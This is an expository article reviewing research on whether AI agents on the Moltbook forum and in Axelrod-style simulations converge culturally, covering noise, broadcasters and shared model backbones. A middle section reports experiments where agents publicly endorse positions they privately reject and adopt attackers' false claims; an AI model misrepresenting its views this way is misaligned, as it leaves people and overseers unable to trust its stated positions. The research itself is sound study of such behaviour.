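Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a forum similar to Reddit, where AI agents post, comment and vote in topical communities called submolts. Its agents run on OpenClaw, software that typically has them check the site every few hours. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) analysed 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the period up to 8 February.

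They used a program that turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers representing its content. The cosine similarity of two vectors is near 1 if the texts are very similar in content and near 0 if they have little in common. For each pair of days, they compared the centroids, which are the average vectors of each day's posts, and calculated the average similarity between individual posts. The centroids soon became almost identical from day to day, but the individual posts stayed dissimilar.

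Stable centroids are weak evidence of convergence, because averaging thousands of posts cancels out what is particular to each. If pairs of posts have an average similarity of 0.1, the centroids of two days with 10,000 posts each have a similarity of 0.999. The centroid of a day with 20 posts would have a similarity of about 0.83 to either of them, even if agents wrote about the same mix of subjects. Moltbook grew from 19 active agents to more than 20,000 within a week, so the rapid stabilisation may partly reflect larger samples.

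The researchers also followed individual agents.

| Possible change | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drift over time | Distance between the centroids of an agent's earlier and later posts | Modest, with no common direction and no general movement towards the centre |
| Response to votes | Whether an agent's next posts move towards its highest-rated recent posts and away from its lowest-rated ones | The same as with randomly shuffled votes |
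| Response to another agent | Similarity to a post the agent commented on, in its own posts before and after the comment | About the same as for a random post from that day |

The last measure comes closest to Axelrod's copying step. With windows of 20 posts, it is the average similarity of the agent's next 20 posts to the target post, minus the average for its previous 20. A positive value means the agent's writing became more like what it had read, but the values centred on zero.

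This rules out a strong and general tendency for agents to write like those they reply to, but the test could miss narrower influence. If one of the 20 later posts repeated the target exactly and the rest stayed at a similarity of 0.1, the average would rise by only 0.045. The test could also miss an agent that changed its view on the subject of the post and then wrote about something else. It favours unusually active agents as well, since filling both windows takes 40 posts and the average author wrote fewer than eight. Two accounts wrote about 18% of all comments, and accounts that comment this much may respond little to what others wrote.

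### Community norms and stated personas

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,335 agents on Moltbook until the end of February. They concluded that agents converge on the norms of their communities, respond to social rewards and drift away from their stated personas.

To find norms, the researchers grouped the posts in each of 189 submolts by content. Another language model then judged whether the posts at the centre of each group followed a clear convention. In 130 of the submolts (68.8%), at least one group did. The posts therefore contain recurring patterns, but this doesn't show that agents learned them from each other or became more alike over time. Agents with similar instructions could produce the same patterns independently.

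Of all posts, 57.2% used the fixed format of mbc-20, a system for creating and trading tokens. Agents published 356,389 such posts on 9 February alone, the day after the data of Li, Li and Zhou end, so the two studies describe rather different periods. Some agents responded to these posts by complaining rather than by imitating them. Of 886 posts that discussed them in communities devoted to other subjects, 305 complained, often about spam.

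Feng and colleagues measured persona drift by comparing each agent's description of itself with what it wrote. Among agents active for at least a week, the average similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 over the whole week. But randomly pairing descriptions with other agents' texts gave a median similarity of 0.491. Most agents' writing therefore had little connection to their personas even on the first day, much as in the conversations that Atif and colleagues studied.

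A larger drop followed each agent's most upvoted post, with the average similarity of posts to the persona falling from 0.345 to 0.256. Of the 9,214 agents tested, 71% moved away from their persona. The votes may not be the cause, because similarity was declining over time anyway, and an agent that started creating tokens would also have moved away from its persona. Li, Li and Zhou used a better test of whether votes influence content, comparing real votes with shuffled ones, and found no effect. An agent can also abandon its persona without becoming more like any other agent.

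The evidence on emotions is mixed too. Feng and colleagues found that 13.7% of comments under hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts, although a provocative subject could have made both the posts and the comments hostile. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) found little evidence that sentiment on Moltbook spread with a delay. Negative posts tended to get neutral responses.

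### Human steering and sorting

Moltbook's agents were less independent than they appeared. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that a security breach revealed that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have. People could also post directly under any agent's name.

Ning Li estimated human influence from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person may prompt it at any time. For 9,838 agents with at least five posts, he divided the standard deviation of the intervals by their mean. The result was below 0.5 for 15.3% of the agents, which suggests that they acted on their own, and above 1 for 54.8%, which suggests human prompting. The rest were unclear. After a 44-hour shutdown that required owners to reconnect their agents, 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours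 had irregular timing, which is consistent with people operating them directly. Irregular timing is imperfect evidence, however, because an agent that wakes on schedule but doesn't always post will also leave uneven gaps.

Owners could hide adaptation if they keep giving their agents new subjects, or make it seem to happen if many of them direct their agents to the same craze. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), an interview study of owners, describes them as sustaining their agents' novelty amid "semantic collapse", so some of Moltbook's lasting variety may come from people.

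Agents that hardly change could also form distinctive communities by joining, and staying in, those they already resemble. In a longer study, *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed 42 submolts over 100 days. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 of them and significantly less alike in eight, while the vocabularies of different submolts moved apart. Yet agents that were active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks did not become more alike. Newcomers' first posts were more similar to the submolt they joined (0.47 on average) than to a random other one (0.34). Agents whose posts were typical of their submolt also stayed slightly longer, 3.69 weeks on average against 3.40.

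Agents in Axelrod's model stay where they are and their cultures change, whereas agents on Moltbook seem mostly to keep their style and choose where to post. But agents that adapt quickly to a submolt could produce some of the same results. An agent can read a submolt before first posting there, and what it reads enters its context. Agents' first posts were closer to the submolt's style than their profile descriptions were, which fits both explanations.

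### Why the laboratory and Moltbook differ

Rewards explain part of the difference. In the naming game, an agent loses points until it matches its partners, whereas votes on Moltbook had no clear effect on what agents wrote next. But agents can copy others without a reward, as they did when they adopted false claims and other participants' words.

When the researchers measured the change may matter more. In the laboratory, they usually asked the same question again while the other agents' answers were still in the context. Researchers studying Moltbook looked at an agent's later posts on any subject, which it may have written in a new context. A change that lasted only as long as the conversation would look like strong copying in the laboratory but would not show up in the Moltbook posts.

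Memory determines how long such a change can last, and the effect of memory depends on what the agent remembers. A record of partners' choices carried influence into the next round of the naming game, but in the experiment by Ni and Zou, a record of the agent's own answer protected it from influence. It is unclear how much Moltbook's agents remember. Li, Li and Zhou list the site's agents as having memory, while Li, Han and colleagues write that the agents don't appear to have an explicit memory of their own past.

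Agents can copy each other after brief contact. In the discussions with attackers, five of the six models reached half their final rate of false answers within one round, although the attackers repeated their claim and every agent took part in the same conversation. On Moltbook, 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post instead of continuing an exchange, and pairs of agents seldom commented on each other's posts.

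The subject also matters. The letters in the naming game have no meaning, as in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiment, so the results probably overstate how easily values spread. None of these experiments varied reward, memory and subject separately with the same agents, so the importance of each is uncertain.

### Saying the same thing and holding the same value

An agent that repeats another's answer may have accepted it or may only be going along with it. Psychologists call these private acceptance and public compliance. If AI agents only comply, a group can appear to agree while its members would still make different decisions on their own.

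YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, looked for compliance in groups of 20 agents discussing policies such as a compulsory return to the office. The prompts gave 16 of the agents a private objection, told them that they wanted to fit in, and suggested that most others supported the policy. Across eight models, 64–94% of these agents did not oppose the policy in public. The range was 52–92% when the prompts left out both the wish to fit in and the suggestion of majority support.

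Counting neutral statements as conforming probably makes these percentages overstate compliance. The agents also gave their private views before the discussion, so an agent that the discussion persuaded would look like one hiding its objection.

Huang and colleagues asked agents privately for their answers again after every round and found the opposite mismatch. With three attackers, agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. To check whether agents were just summarising the discussion, the researchers asked some of them again, separately requesting their own answer and the group's conclusion. Agents repeated 86.4% of their false answers when asked for their own view. Agents can therefore agree or disagree with a claim without the transcript showing it.

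The contrast may arise because the objection in the experiment by YS stayed in the agent's prompt throughout, while the agents in the factual discussions had only their training to set against what they read. Agents can also maintain objections privately in other settings. In one case in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), an agent switched to supporting a promotion in public but still objected to it off the record.

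Ni and Zou examined models' internal activity on questions that required an unstated intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. An agent may say "Rome" because its peers do, but its internal activity can still contain "Spain". Ni and Zou used a method that lists the words a model is close to producing. They measured how often the original intermediate step was among the top 100 words and subtracted the rate for an unrelated one. Among agents that had adopted their peers' answer, the difference was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.24 for Gemma, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.03 for Llama. When the agent's earlier answer was hidden, the difference was between 0.25 and 0.43 for all four models.

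This shows that a model can state one answer while processing information that points to another. It does not show that the model believes the original answer, since the question alone can lead it to represent "Spain". The models also represented the country corresponding to their peers' answer. Questions about values often involve no single unstated fact that researchers could look for in the same way.

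To find out whether an agent's values have changed, researchers could question it privately before and after a discussion, asking explicitly for its own view. They should also ask about related topics that the discussion didn't cover. Suppose an agent opposes a higher retirement age, hears an argument about fairness to younger workers, and then supports one. Its answers about public debt or housing may also change if it has adopted fairness to younger workers as a value, but they should stay the same if it has adopted only the conclusion about retirement. Researchers could also test the agent's practical choices, because models' reported values predict their choices only weakly.

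*Phantom Consensus* (2026) records agents' private decisions, shows them ambiguous public comments, and asks what they think the group privately believes. It then reveals the group's real private decisions. If an agent that had changed its decision now returns to its original one, a mistaken impression of the others probably caused the change.

Even then, "private" means only that other agents cannot see the answer. The answer still depends on the agent's current context. For an agent whose model weights are frozen, holding a new value means that something in its memory keeps affecting its decisions, including those about new subjects.

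Compliance can still spread a position that few agents hold, because other agents can copy only what they read. If 16 of 20 agents object to a policy but all 20 write that they support it, a newcomer sees unanimous support. YS tested whether one open objection would break such a false consensus. For seven of the eight models, public opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26% of scenarios.

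## The effect of random changes

The separate regions in Axelrod's model last only because agents change solely by copying each other. Axelrod suggested adding spontaneous changes of trait, which he called cultural drift, and thought this might be both the most interesting extension of the model and the hardest to analyse. Rare random changes remove variety, although they might be expected to add it.

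### How one change can merge two regions

Suppose five agents on a line, each with three features, have settled into two regions. The third and fourth agents share no traits, so copying has stopped. Then the third agent's trait on the second feature changes at random from 2 to 5.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 123 | 123 | 123 | 456 | 456 |
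| Agent 3 changes at random | 123 | 123 | 153 | 456 | 456 |
| Agents 2 and 1 copy the 5 | 153 | 153 | 153 | 456 | 456 |
| One possible end | 456 | 456 | 456 | 456 | 456 |

Once all five agents have a 5 on the second feature, they can't lose it by copying. Every pair of neighbours then shares at least one trait, so copying can stop only when all five are identical. They may all end with 456, 153 or a mixture such as 156.

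The random change doesn't always lead to a merger. The third agent may copy the 2 back from the second agent, which closes the boundary again. It may also copy the 4 and the 6 from the fourth agent, which only moves the boundary one place to the left. But further random changes will reopen the boundary, and the two regions need to merge only once.

Klemm and colleagues give a similar example with 11 agents on a line, which had frozen into seven regions. One random change reopened a boundary but left seven regions. A second change opened two boundaries at once, and the agents settled into five regions.

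On a line of agents, the number of regions can't rise again if copying has time to finish after each random change. Neighbours on either side of a boundary between regions differ on every feature, but a random change can create new differences on only one. Copying can move a difference along the line, or bring two differences on the same feature together so that they merge or cancel out, but it can't create one. In a simulation of 1,000 agents, the number of boundaries fell exponentially, because each boundary had the same chance of disappearing after a random change, however many others remained.

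### How often agents can change

In *Global culture*, Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues (2003) tested whether regions on a square grid are equally fragile. They let 10,000 agents with F = 10 and q = 60 freeze, changed one trait at random, let the grid freeze again, and repeated the cycle. The largest region usually grew in each cycle, until one culture filled the grid.

The next simulations added random changes while agents were still copying. After each step, with probability r, the program picked a random agent and a random feature and drew a new trait for it. Without noise, a grid of 2,500 agents with ten features stayed divided when q, the number of possible traits per feature, was above about 50. With noise, q made almost no difference except through the effective noise rate, which is r(1 − 1/q) because an average of one draw in q leaves the trait unchanged. Even extremely rare noise led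 to a monoculture at values of q that would otherwise have kept the grid divided.

What matters is whether one disturbance dies out before the next one arrives. Klemm and colleagues estimated how long this takes by assuming that any two agents can meet. Suppose everyone has the same culture and one agent acquires a new trait. The number of agents with this trait is equally likely to rise or fall by one at each change. It reaches x with probability 1/x, and if it does, the population spends N steps there on average, where N is the number of agents. The average time T until everyone agrees again is therefore

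T = N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1)) ≈ N ln N.

The switch from one culture to disorder should occur when r is about 1/T. For 100 agents, T is about 460 steps, so r is about 0.002. For 10,000 agents, T is about 92,000 steps, so r is about 0.00001. Each step gives one agent a turn, so the switch should occur when each agent changes at random about once in 460 turns in the small population and once in 92,000 in the large one. Simulations with different population sizes followed a single curve when plotted against r × N ln N, which supports the estimate. When the agents are arranged on a line, a change has to spread further, and T grows with N² instead of N ln N.

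Below this threshold, the population shares one culture most of the time. Occasionally a new trait takes over, so the shared culture slowly changes and can become any of the q^F possibilities. Above the threshold, new changes arrive before copying has removed the old ones, so stable regions can't form. Agents then differ from each other but have no lasting groups with distinct cultures, a condition some sociologists call anomie. San Miguel, Eguíluz and colleagues, in *Binary and Multivariate Stochastic Models of Consensus Formation*, explain the two outcomes by two general effects of noise, which can free a population from a frozen arrangement but also creates disorder when it accumulates.

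The same noise can therefore have opposite effects in populations of different sizes. *Consensus and diversity in multi-state noisy voter models* (Herrerías-Azcué and Galla, 2019) showed this with a simpler model, in which each agent has a single opinion, can copy any other agent, and sometimes changes its opinion at random. At the same noise rate, 50 agents were often unanimous, while 500 rarely were. With two possible opinions, the calculated threshold between these behaviours at this noise rate is 100 agents.

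Rare noise can take a long time to produce a monoculture. In simulations of 100 agents by De Sanctis and Galla, this time grew as they lowered the noise rate. It also grew when agents had to share more than a minimum number of features before they could interact. This threshold did not prevent a monoculture, at least at the low values they could simulate for long enough.

Noise also makes Axelrod's similarity rule much less important. When Klemm and colleagues let agents copy any neighbour, however different, the size of the largest region depended on noise and population size in the same way as it did under Axelrod's rule. Language-model agents don't need to share an answer before they can influence each other, so the result with noise may apply to them better than Axelrod's original result.

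### Dropping ties to strangers

*Homophily, Cultural Drift and the Co-Evolution of Cultural Groups* (Centola, González-Avella and colleagues, 2007) tries to protect diversity by letting agents replace their neighbours. If an agent meets a neighbour with whom it has nothing in common, it drops the tie and forms one with a random agent elsewhere. Otherwise the agents copy as in Axelrod's model.

Without noise, this rule makes a monoculture more likely at moderate values of q. An agent that would have been stuck with a neighbor it shared no traits with now gets new partners until it shares a trait with one of them. For 10,000 agents with F = 10, the threshold for lasting diversity rose from q = 60 to about 1,000. Above that, the network broke into disconnected groups, each with its own culture. At extremely high q, about 20,000, many agents never found anyone to copy and kept changing partners.

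Centola and colleagues added noise at a rate of r = 0.00001 to a population of 1,024 agents with three features. At q = 20, the agents still ended in a monoculture. At q = 100, the separate groups survived, whereas on a fixed grid the same noise reduced them to a single group. Random changes sometimes altered a group's culture, but its members stayed together.

The groups survive because an agent forms a new tie only after dropping an old one, and it drops a tie to a member of its own group only if the two have nothing in common. If agents have F features, one random change still leaves an agent sharing F − 1 of them with its group. To lose a tie, the agent would have to change on every feature before copying restored any of them. Centola and colleagues put the chance of this at roughly 1/N^F for N agents, or one in 10^40 for 10,000 agents with ten features.

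The noise in this test was mild, at about one-fourteenth of the threshold of 1/(N ln N) for 1,024 agents. Flache and Macy (2011), in *Local Convergence and Global Diversity*, made the test harder by giving agents up to 84 neighbours instead of four and by adding selection errors, in which an agent interacts with a neighbour it would otherwise have ignored, or ignores one it would have interacted with. Dropping ties then did little to protect diversity, and the largest region could include about 90% of 10,000 agents.

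A rule that cuts ties only at zero overlap would almost never apply to AI agents, because even agents with different personas share many answers. Developers could set a higher threshold, but agents would then also drop ties to members of their own group more easily.

### Influence from several neighbours at once

Flache and Macy argue that diversity is so fragile in Axelrod's model because agents copy one neighbour at a time. An agent with a new trait can pass it to a neighbour even if everyone else around that neighbour disagrees. In their own model, an agent considers all its neighbours together:

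1. Include each neighbour with a probability equal to its overlap with the agent, apart from occasional selection errors.
2. Pick a random feature on which the agent could change.
3. Adopt the trait that most of the included neighbours have, but keep the current trait in a tie.

Suppose an agent has 84 neighbours that share its culture, and one of them changes a trait at random. The agent will almost always include many of the other 83 in the vote, so the new trait is outvoted and doesn't spread. The neighbour that changed will usually return to the majority trait when it updates that feature. The new trait can spread only if the agent happens to include very few other neighbours.

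Flache and Macy compared the rules at F = 5 and q = 15, averaging 50 runs for each setting. They gave random changes and selection errors the same probability, which they varied from one in a million to one in ten. The table shows the largest region's share of a population of 10,000 agents.

| Rule | Noise of one in a million | Highest share at any noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copy one neighbour | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
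| Copy one neighbour, drop ties to strangers | – | about 90% |
| Follow several neighbours, regardless of similarity | 7% | 81% |
| Follow several neighbours, favouring similar ones | 2% | 6% |

When agents copied one neighbour, almost no noise rate allowed stable and distinct cultures to coexist. In the population of 10,000, one culture took over at a noise rate of one in a million, and at one in 10,000 the average region had only 1.24 members. For 100 agents, the corresponding rates were one in 10,000 and one in 100. Klemm and colleagues' estimate falls between the two rates in both cases.

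Under the last rule in the table, no run ended in either monoculture or anomie, even when the noise rate reached one in ten. Larger populations also kept more diversity than smaller ones, the reverse of Axelrod's result. With 100 agents, the largest region still covered about 84% of the grid at noise rates of one in 1,000 or more.

This protection may be temporary. Flache and Macy continued some runs at a noise rate of one in 1,000 for ten times as long. The largest region grew from 82% to 94% of the population with 100 agents, and from 2.7% to 3.0% with 10,000, so Flache and Macy don't rule out an eventual monoculture. In *Another phase transition in the Axelrod model*, Stivala and Keeler (2016) write that influence from several neighbours removes the transition caused by noise, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

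The rule also requires an agent's neighbours to be neighbours of each other, because otherwise they have no reason to share a culture and outvote a deviation. The rule may also fail for opinions measured on a scale, as in many survey answers. Flache and Macy cite their earlier work with Takács, in which even one feature measured on a scale produced a monoculture, no matter how many unordered features the agents had.

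Language-model agents often read several messages before they answer, so this rule resembles their situation more closely than copying one neighbour does. It fits some of the experiments described earlier, such as the one in which agents chose the letter that most of their recent partners had used. But Huang, Zou and colleagues found, in discussions with a single attacker, that a majority does not always correct a deviation. The attacker kept repeating its claim, whereas an agent that changes by chance has no instruction to persist. Majority influence might therefore protect a group of AI agents from accidental changes but not from a persistent member.

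### Traits on a continuous scale

Campos, Reia and Fontanari (2025), in *Non-equilibrium phase transition and cultural drift in the continuous-trait Axelrod model*, replaced Axelrod's discrete traits with numbers between 0 and 1. Two agents agree on a feature if their numbers differ by no more than a threshold d. The rest of Axelrod's rule is unchanged, so an agent copies a number only if it differs from its own by more than d. Copying is noisy. Each copied number differs from the original by a random error, and σ sets the typical size of this error.

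With two features and perfect copying, the grid stayed divided into many small domains when d was below about 0.078. Above that, a few large domains remained, and at d = 0.1 the largest held about 57% of the agents on average. Copying errors made a single domain more likely to take over, as rare noise does in the original model.

The errors also favoured particular opinions. In runs that settled, the agents' numbers gathered around either d or 1 − d, although the rules gave no opinion an advantage. An opinion survives copying if the copy lands within d of the original. In the middle of the scale, an error can carry the copy too far in either direction. At d, an error can't carry it too far down, because the scale ends at 0. For d = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, a copy stays within the threshold 81% of the time at 0.1 but only 68% of the time at 0.5. At 0 the figure is again 68%, because every error moves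 the copy upwards.

Larger grids and larger errors often prevented the agents from settling. In one set of runs, Campos and colleagues started with a grid of 10,000 agents whose numbers were all below 0.3. With σ = 0.02, errors accumulated until some agents had moved close to the other end of the scale. The researchers conclude that large societies are unlikely to converge fully. However, their figures for the largest domain exclude runs that did not settle within a time limit.

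Reia, Campos and Fontanari (2026), in *Revisiting the non-equilibrium phase transitions of the continuous-trait Axelrod model*, simulated larger grids but only with perfect copying, so the findings about noise still rest on the earlier simulations. They found that, without noise, the number of domains per agent drops abruptly from about 0.089 to zero at d = 0.078, rather than falling smoothly to zero as the 2025 results suggested. Averaging had hidden the drop because some runs near the threshold ended in many domains and others in few.

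### What counts as noise in a language model

Language-model agents can change their answers even when no other agent influences them, for at least three reasons. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software usually draws one at random using those probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. The wording of a question or the order of its options may also vary. Software that shortens an agent's memory may leave out or distort what the agent said before.

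These changes don't all last. In Axelrod's model, a random change stays until the agent copies something else. If a language model draws an unusual answer and the software deletes it, it doesn't affect the next answer. If the answer stays in the agent's context, the agent may stick to it, as agents in Ni and Zou's experiment did with answers they could see. Another agent may read the unusual answer and adopt it, even if the first agent never repeats it. An error in a memory summary is closer to Axelrod's cultural drift, because it affects every later answer that depends on the summary.

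Random changes in agents' answers are probably frequent by the theory's standards. If an agent had a 1% chance of changing each answer, it would change about two when answering the 223 questions of *Beyond Alignment* a second time. For a population of 100, Klemm and colleagues' threshold is about one change per 460 turns. If agents kept their new answers and every possible answer was equally likely, the theory would predict anomie.

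A language model gives some answers a higher probability than others, so drawing words at random favours those answers. If a summary loses an unusual opinion, the model fills the gap with what it would normally say. Changes in wording can also favour an answer, for example if a model tends to choose the first option in a list. The theory leaves out this kind of preference. *Zealots in multi-state noisy voter models* (2020) explicitly assumes that neither opinion has an intrinsic advantage when it describes how a population with two opinions behaves.

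In the model of Herrerías-Azcué and Galla, random changes can favour one opinion over the other. As with Lanchier's centrists and extremists, copying doesn't change the expected number of agents with either opinion, so an opinion's average share in the long run depends only on the random changes. If 90% of random draws give answer A, A's average share is 90%, whatever the population size and however often agents copy. The same holds for each feature in Axelrod's model if all agents have the same number of neighbours.

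Copying still affects how the answers are distributed. If random changes are rare, all agents agree most of the time, and 90% of that time they agree on A. If random changes are frequent, about 90% of agents choose A at any moment. Suppose each of the 223 questions has ten options, one of which the model favours in this way. With rare changes, the shared culture would contain about 201 of the favoured answers on average, compared with about 22 if all options were equally likely, so it would no longer drift freely among all possible cultures. With frequent changes, any two agents would still agree on at least 81% of the questions, so what the theory calls anomie would look much like a monoculture.

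Research on iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the previous learner's output, reaches a similar result. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) explains it for Bayesian learners, which combine what they observe with a prior, their expectations beforehand. After enough repetitions, the distribution of answers matches the prior, whatever the first learner saw. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), Ren and colleagues proved that this also holds for language models if their in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) does not assume that models have priors as people do, and instead looks for the attractors towards which repeated retelling drifts.

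This assumes that every agent has the same bias. If the bias comes partly from personas, random changes can preserve diversity. Suppose half the agents have a persona that favours answer A and the other half have a persona that favours answer B. Each time an agent updates, it either copies a random member of the population or returns to the answer its persona favours. Agents give their own persona's answer 75% of the time if half of all updates are returns, but only 55% of the time if one in ten is, which makes the two groups hard to tell apart.

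The outcome therefore depends on which answers agents return to when they forget. Clearing an agent's conversation while keeping its persona removes what it copied from others and restores some of the original differences between agents. A faulty summary that drops the persona reduces those differences, because the agent then returns to the answers of its backbone model, which many other agents may share. Even keeping the persona in the prompt may not be enough, since many agents never express its values. To find out which answers random changes favour, researchers could ask an agent the same questions many times in fresh conversations, with and without its persona, and compare how often it gives each answer.

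## Influence from a source that all agents share

In the models described so far, agents influence only each other. But people also watch the same television channels, and AI agents often run on the same model or read the same documents. Axelrod mentioned public education and broadcasting as a possible extension of his model. Researchers who added a broadcaster were surprised to find that sending every agent the same message can leave more cultures than sending none.

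### Adding a broadcaster

Shibanai, Yasuno and Ishiguro (2001), in *Effects of global information feedback on diversity*, studied a broadcaster that reports what is most common in the population. In their first version, an imaginary agent has the most popular trait on every feature and influences everyone as a real neighbour would. In the second, neighbours influence an agent only when their traits match the most common ones in the whole population. In both versions, the population settled earlier and cultural diversity lasted. Shibanai and colleagues suggest that media coverage of society at large could support local minorities.

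González-Avella, Cosenza and Tucci (2005), in *Nonequilibrium transition induced by mass media in a model for social influence*, used a message that never changes. The message is a list of F traits, like an agent's culture, and the program repeats these steps:

1. Pick an agent at random.
2. With probability B, pair it with the message. Otherwise, pair it with a random neighbour.
3. Let the agent interact with its partner with a probability equal to their overlap, and copy one trait if it does.

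With B = 0, this is Axelrod's original model. On a grid of 2,500 agents with F = 10 and q = 35, the whole population ended up with one culture at B = 0, which could be any of the possible cultures. At B = 0.005, everyone adopted the broadcast culture. Above about B = 0.05, several cultures survived, and their number grew as the broadcast became stronger.

González-Avella, Eguíluz and colleagues (*Information feedback and mass media effects in cultural dynamics*, 2007) again tested a message made up of the most common traits, this time across many values of q. Strong messages again increased the number of cultures. But where q was so high that the grid would have stayed divided anyway, a very weak message (B = 0.0005) reduced the number. They compare this to the effect of rare noise, which also reopens closed boundaries.

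### Why a strong message can leave more cultures

Suppose two neighbours, X and Y, have the cultures 512 and 412, and the message is 555. X shares its first trait with the message but Y shares none, so Y can adopt a 5 only by copying it from X. The table shows what happens if X copies from the message twice before Y copies from X.

| | X | Y | Overlap of X and message | Overlap of Y and message | Overlap of X and Y |
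|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 512 | 412 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| X copies the second feature | 552 | 412 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| X copies the third feature | 555 | 412 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

By adopting the message, X lost both traits it shared with Y. Y can now learn from neither X nor the message. If Y had copied the first 5 from X in time, both agents would have kept that 5 and eventually adopted the whole message.

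The outcome depends on how often agents listen to the message rather than to each other. If X and Y have no other neighbours, they end up with different cultures with probability 2B²/(8 − 7B + B²). This probability is 0.3% for B = 0.1, 11% for B = 0.5, 65% for B = 0.9, and 100% for B = 1, because Y then never meets X.

*The media effect in Axelrod's model explained* (Peres and Fontanari, 2011) starts from the case B = 1, in which agents interact only with the message. Agents that share no trait with it at the start never change. By the formula given earlier for neighbours, they make up 33% of the population for F = q = 5. Contact with neighbours can give these agents a trait in common with the message, which can then influence them. When the message is weaker, agents interact with their neighbours more often, so fewer remain out of its reach. The result seemed puzzling because contact with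 neighbours makes agents more alike than the message does in this model, and researchers had expected the opposite.

The number of cultures is also a misleading measure of how divided the population is. In every run by Peres and Fontanari, the largest region had the culture of the message and contained more than half of the agents. The other regions had about three agents each. According to a formula they fitted to their results, a broadcast with B = 0.05 leaves only about 0.2% of the agents outside the largest region. A grid of a million agents would then have one region containing almost everyone and some 600 tiny ones, whereas without a message it would have a single region.

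This dominance depends on how many agents the message can reach. With F = 10 and q = 35, as in the simulations by González-Avella, Cosenza and Tucci, 75% of agents start with nothing in common with the message. A very strong broadcast then converts only a minority, and they found that regions with the message's culture shrank as B increased.

Their threshold of B = 0.05 probably also depends on grid size. An earlier paper by Peres and Fontanari, *Mass media destabilizes the cultural homogeneous regime in Axelrod's model* (2009), concludes that such thresholds exist only on finite grids. On a large enough grid, even an extremely weak message leaves some agents isolated. But a weak message also determines which culture almost everyone adopts, whereas with F = q = 5 and no message, any of 3,125 cultures could take over.

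### Messages that reach everyone

Mazzitello, Candia and Dossetti, in *Effects of Mass Media and Cultural Drift*, changed the rule so that the message can influence every agent. An agent that agrees with the message on m of the F features interacts with it with probability (m + 1)/(F + 1). In the example above, Y would now interact with the message in one meeting out of four. Without noise, change can stop only when all agents have the message's culture, so every finite population eventually reaches that state, even if the message is weak.

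Mazzitello and colleagues also added noise. On a grid of 2,500 agents with F = 10, a noise rate of 0.001 kept the population fragmented without a message. Contrary to the earlier result, a stronger message made agents more alike. A strong enough message made most agents adopt its culture, and stronger messages could overcome more noise. When the researchers switched the message off, the population gradually fragmented again.

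Neighbours can still offer some protection against the message if agents follow several of them at once. In *Effects of Mass Media action on the Axelrod Model with Social Influence*, Rodríguez and Moreno (2010) let each agent adopt the most common trait among itself, the message and the neighbours it resembles enough to include. With three features, the largest region covered most of the grid when q was low or high, but less at intermediate values, such as q = 10 for a weak message. When q is high, an agent usually has no similar neighbours to include. Its own trait and the message's then tie, so the agent picks one at random and gradually comes to match the message. At intermediate values, agents probably have enough similar neighbours to outvote the message.

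### Is a backbone like a broadcaster?

Agents that share a backbone all depend on one source. It affects them even if they share no trait with it, because every word an agent writes comes from its backbone, whatever its persona. No agent can therefore be cut off from the source, as Y is, by having nothing in common with it. The surprising effect of broadcasting depends on agents that are cut off, so a stronger pull from the backbone should make agents more alike, as in the model by Mazzitello and colleagues.

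Their model would still exaggerate the effect of a backbone, because it predicts that all differences disappear without noise. A language-model agent keeps its persona in its context, and the persona can repeatedly shift its answers away from the backbone's usual ones. The backbone's answer to a question also depends on the prompt, so the same model may favour one answer when given a Nigerian persona and another when given a Chinese one. A shared backbone therefore makes agents alike only to the extent that its answers stay the same when the persona changes.

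A document that every agent reads is closer to a broadcaster, because its content is fixed and it enters the context like any other text. A regular summary of what most agents think would resemble the message that Shibanai, Yasuno and Ishiguro studied. Heavy exposure to either kind of text could preserve differences if agents ignored any text that contradicted all their views, but language models have no such rule.

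### What happens when models retell each other's texts

Passing a text from agent to agent and observing how it changes can show the backbone's influence. In an early experiment of this kind, Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, had each of 50 agents in a chain rewrite the previous agent's story. The story sometimes passed through several agents unchanged and then changed suddenly. From the 14th to the 41st agent, its content stayed within a narrow range. Perez and colleagues saw this as a sign that the retelling may have reached an attractor.

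Perez and colleagues also let groups of ten agents exchange stories for ten rounds. The stories in a group usually became more like each other and less like the original ones. This happened fastest when every agent read all the others, more slowly in two loosely connected cliques, and slowest in a ring. Stories did not become more alike when the researchers told agents to make theirs as different as possible. They ran only five simulations for each condition and call these results preliminary.

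Many of the same researchers then measured attractors more systematically in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They asked six models to rephrase, take inspiration from, or continue 20 texts written by people. For each combination of model, task and text, they ran five chains of 50 steps, 1,800 chains in total, and measured the length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity of each text.

To find an attractor, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property at the end of a chain from its value in the initial text:

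final value = I + s × initial value.

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the chain brings the property ever closer to I/(1 − s), the position of the attractor. The study defines the attractor's strength as 1 − s. Suppose I = 0.3 and s = 0.4 for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1. The attractor is then at 0.5 and has a strength of 0.6, so each chain removes 60% of a text's distance from it. A text that starts at −0.5 is at 0.1 after one chain, and one that starts at 0.9 is at 0.66.

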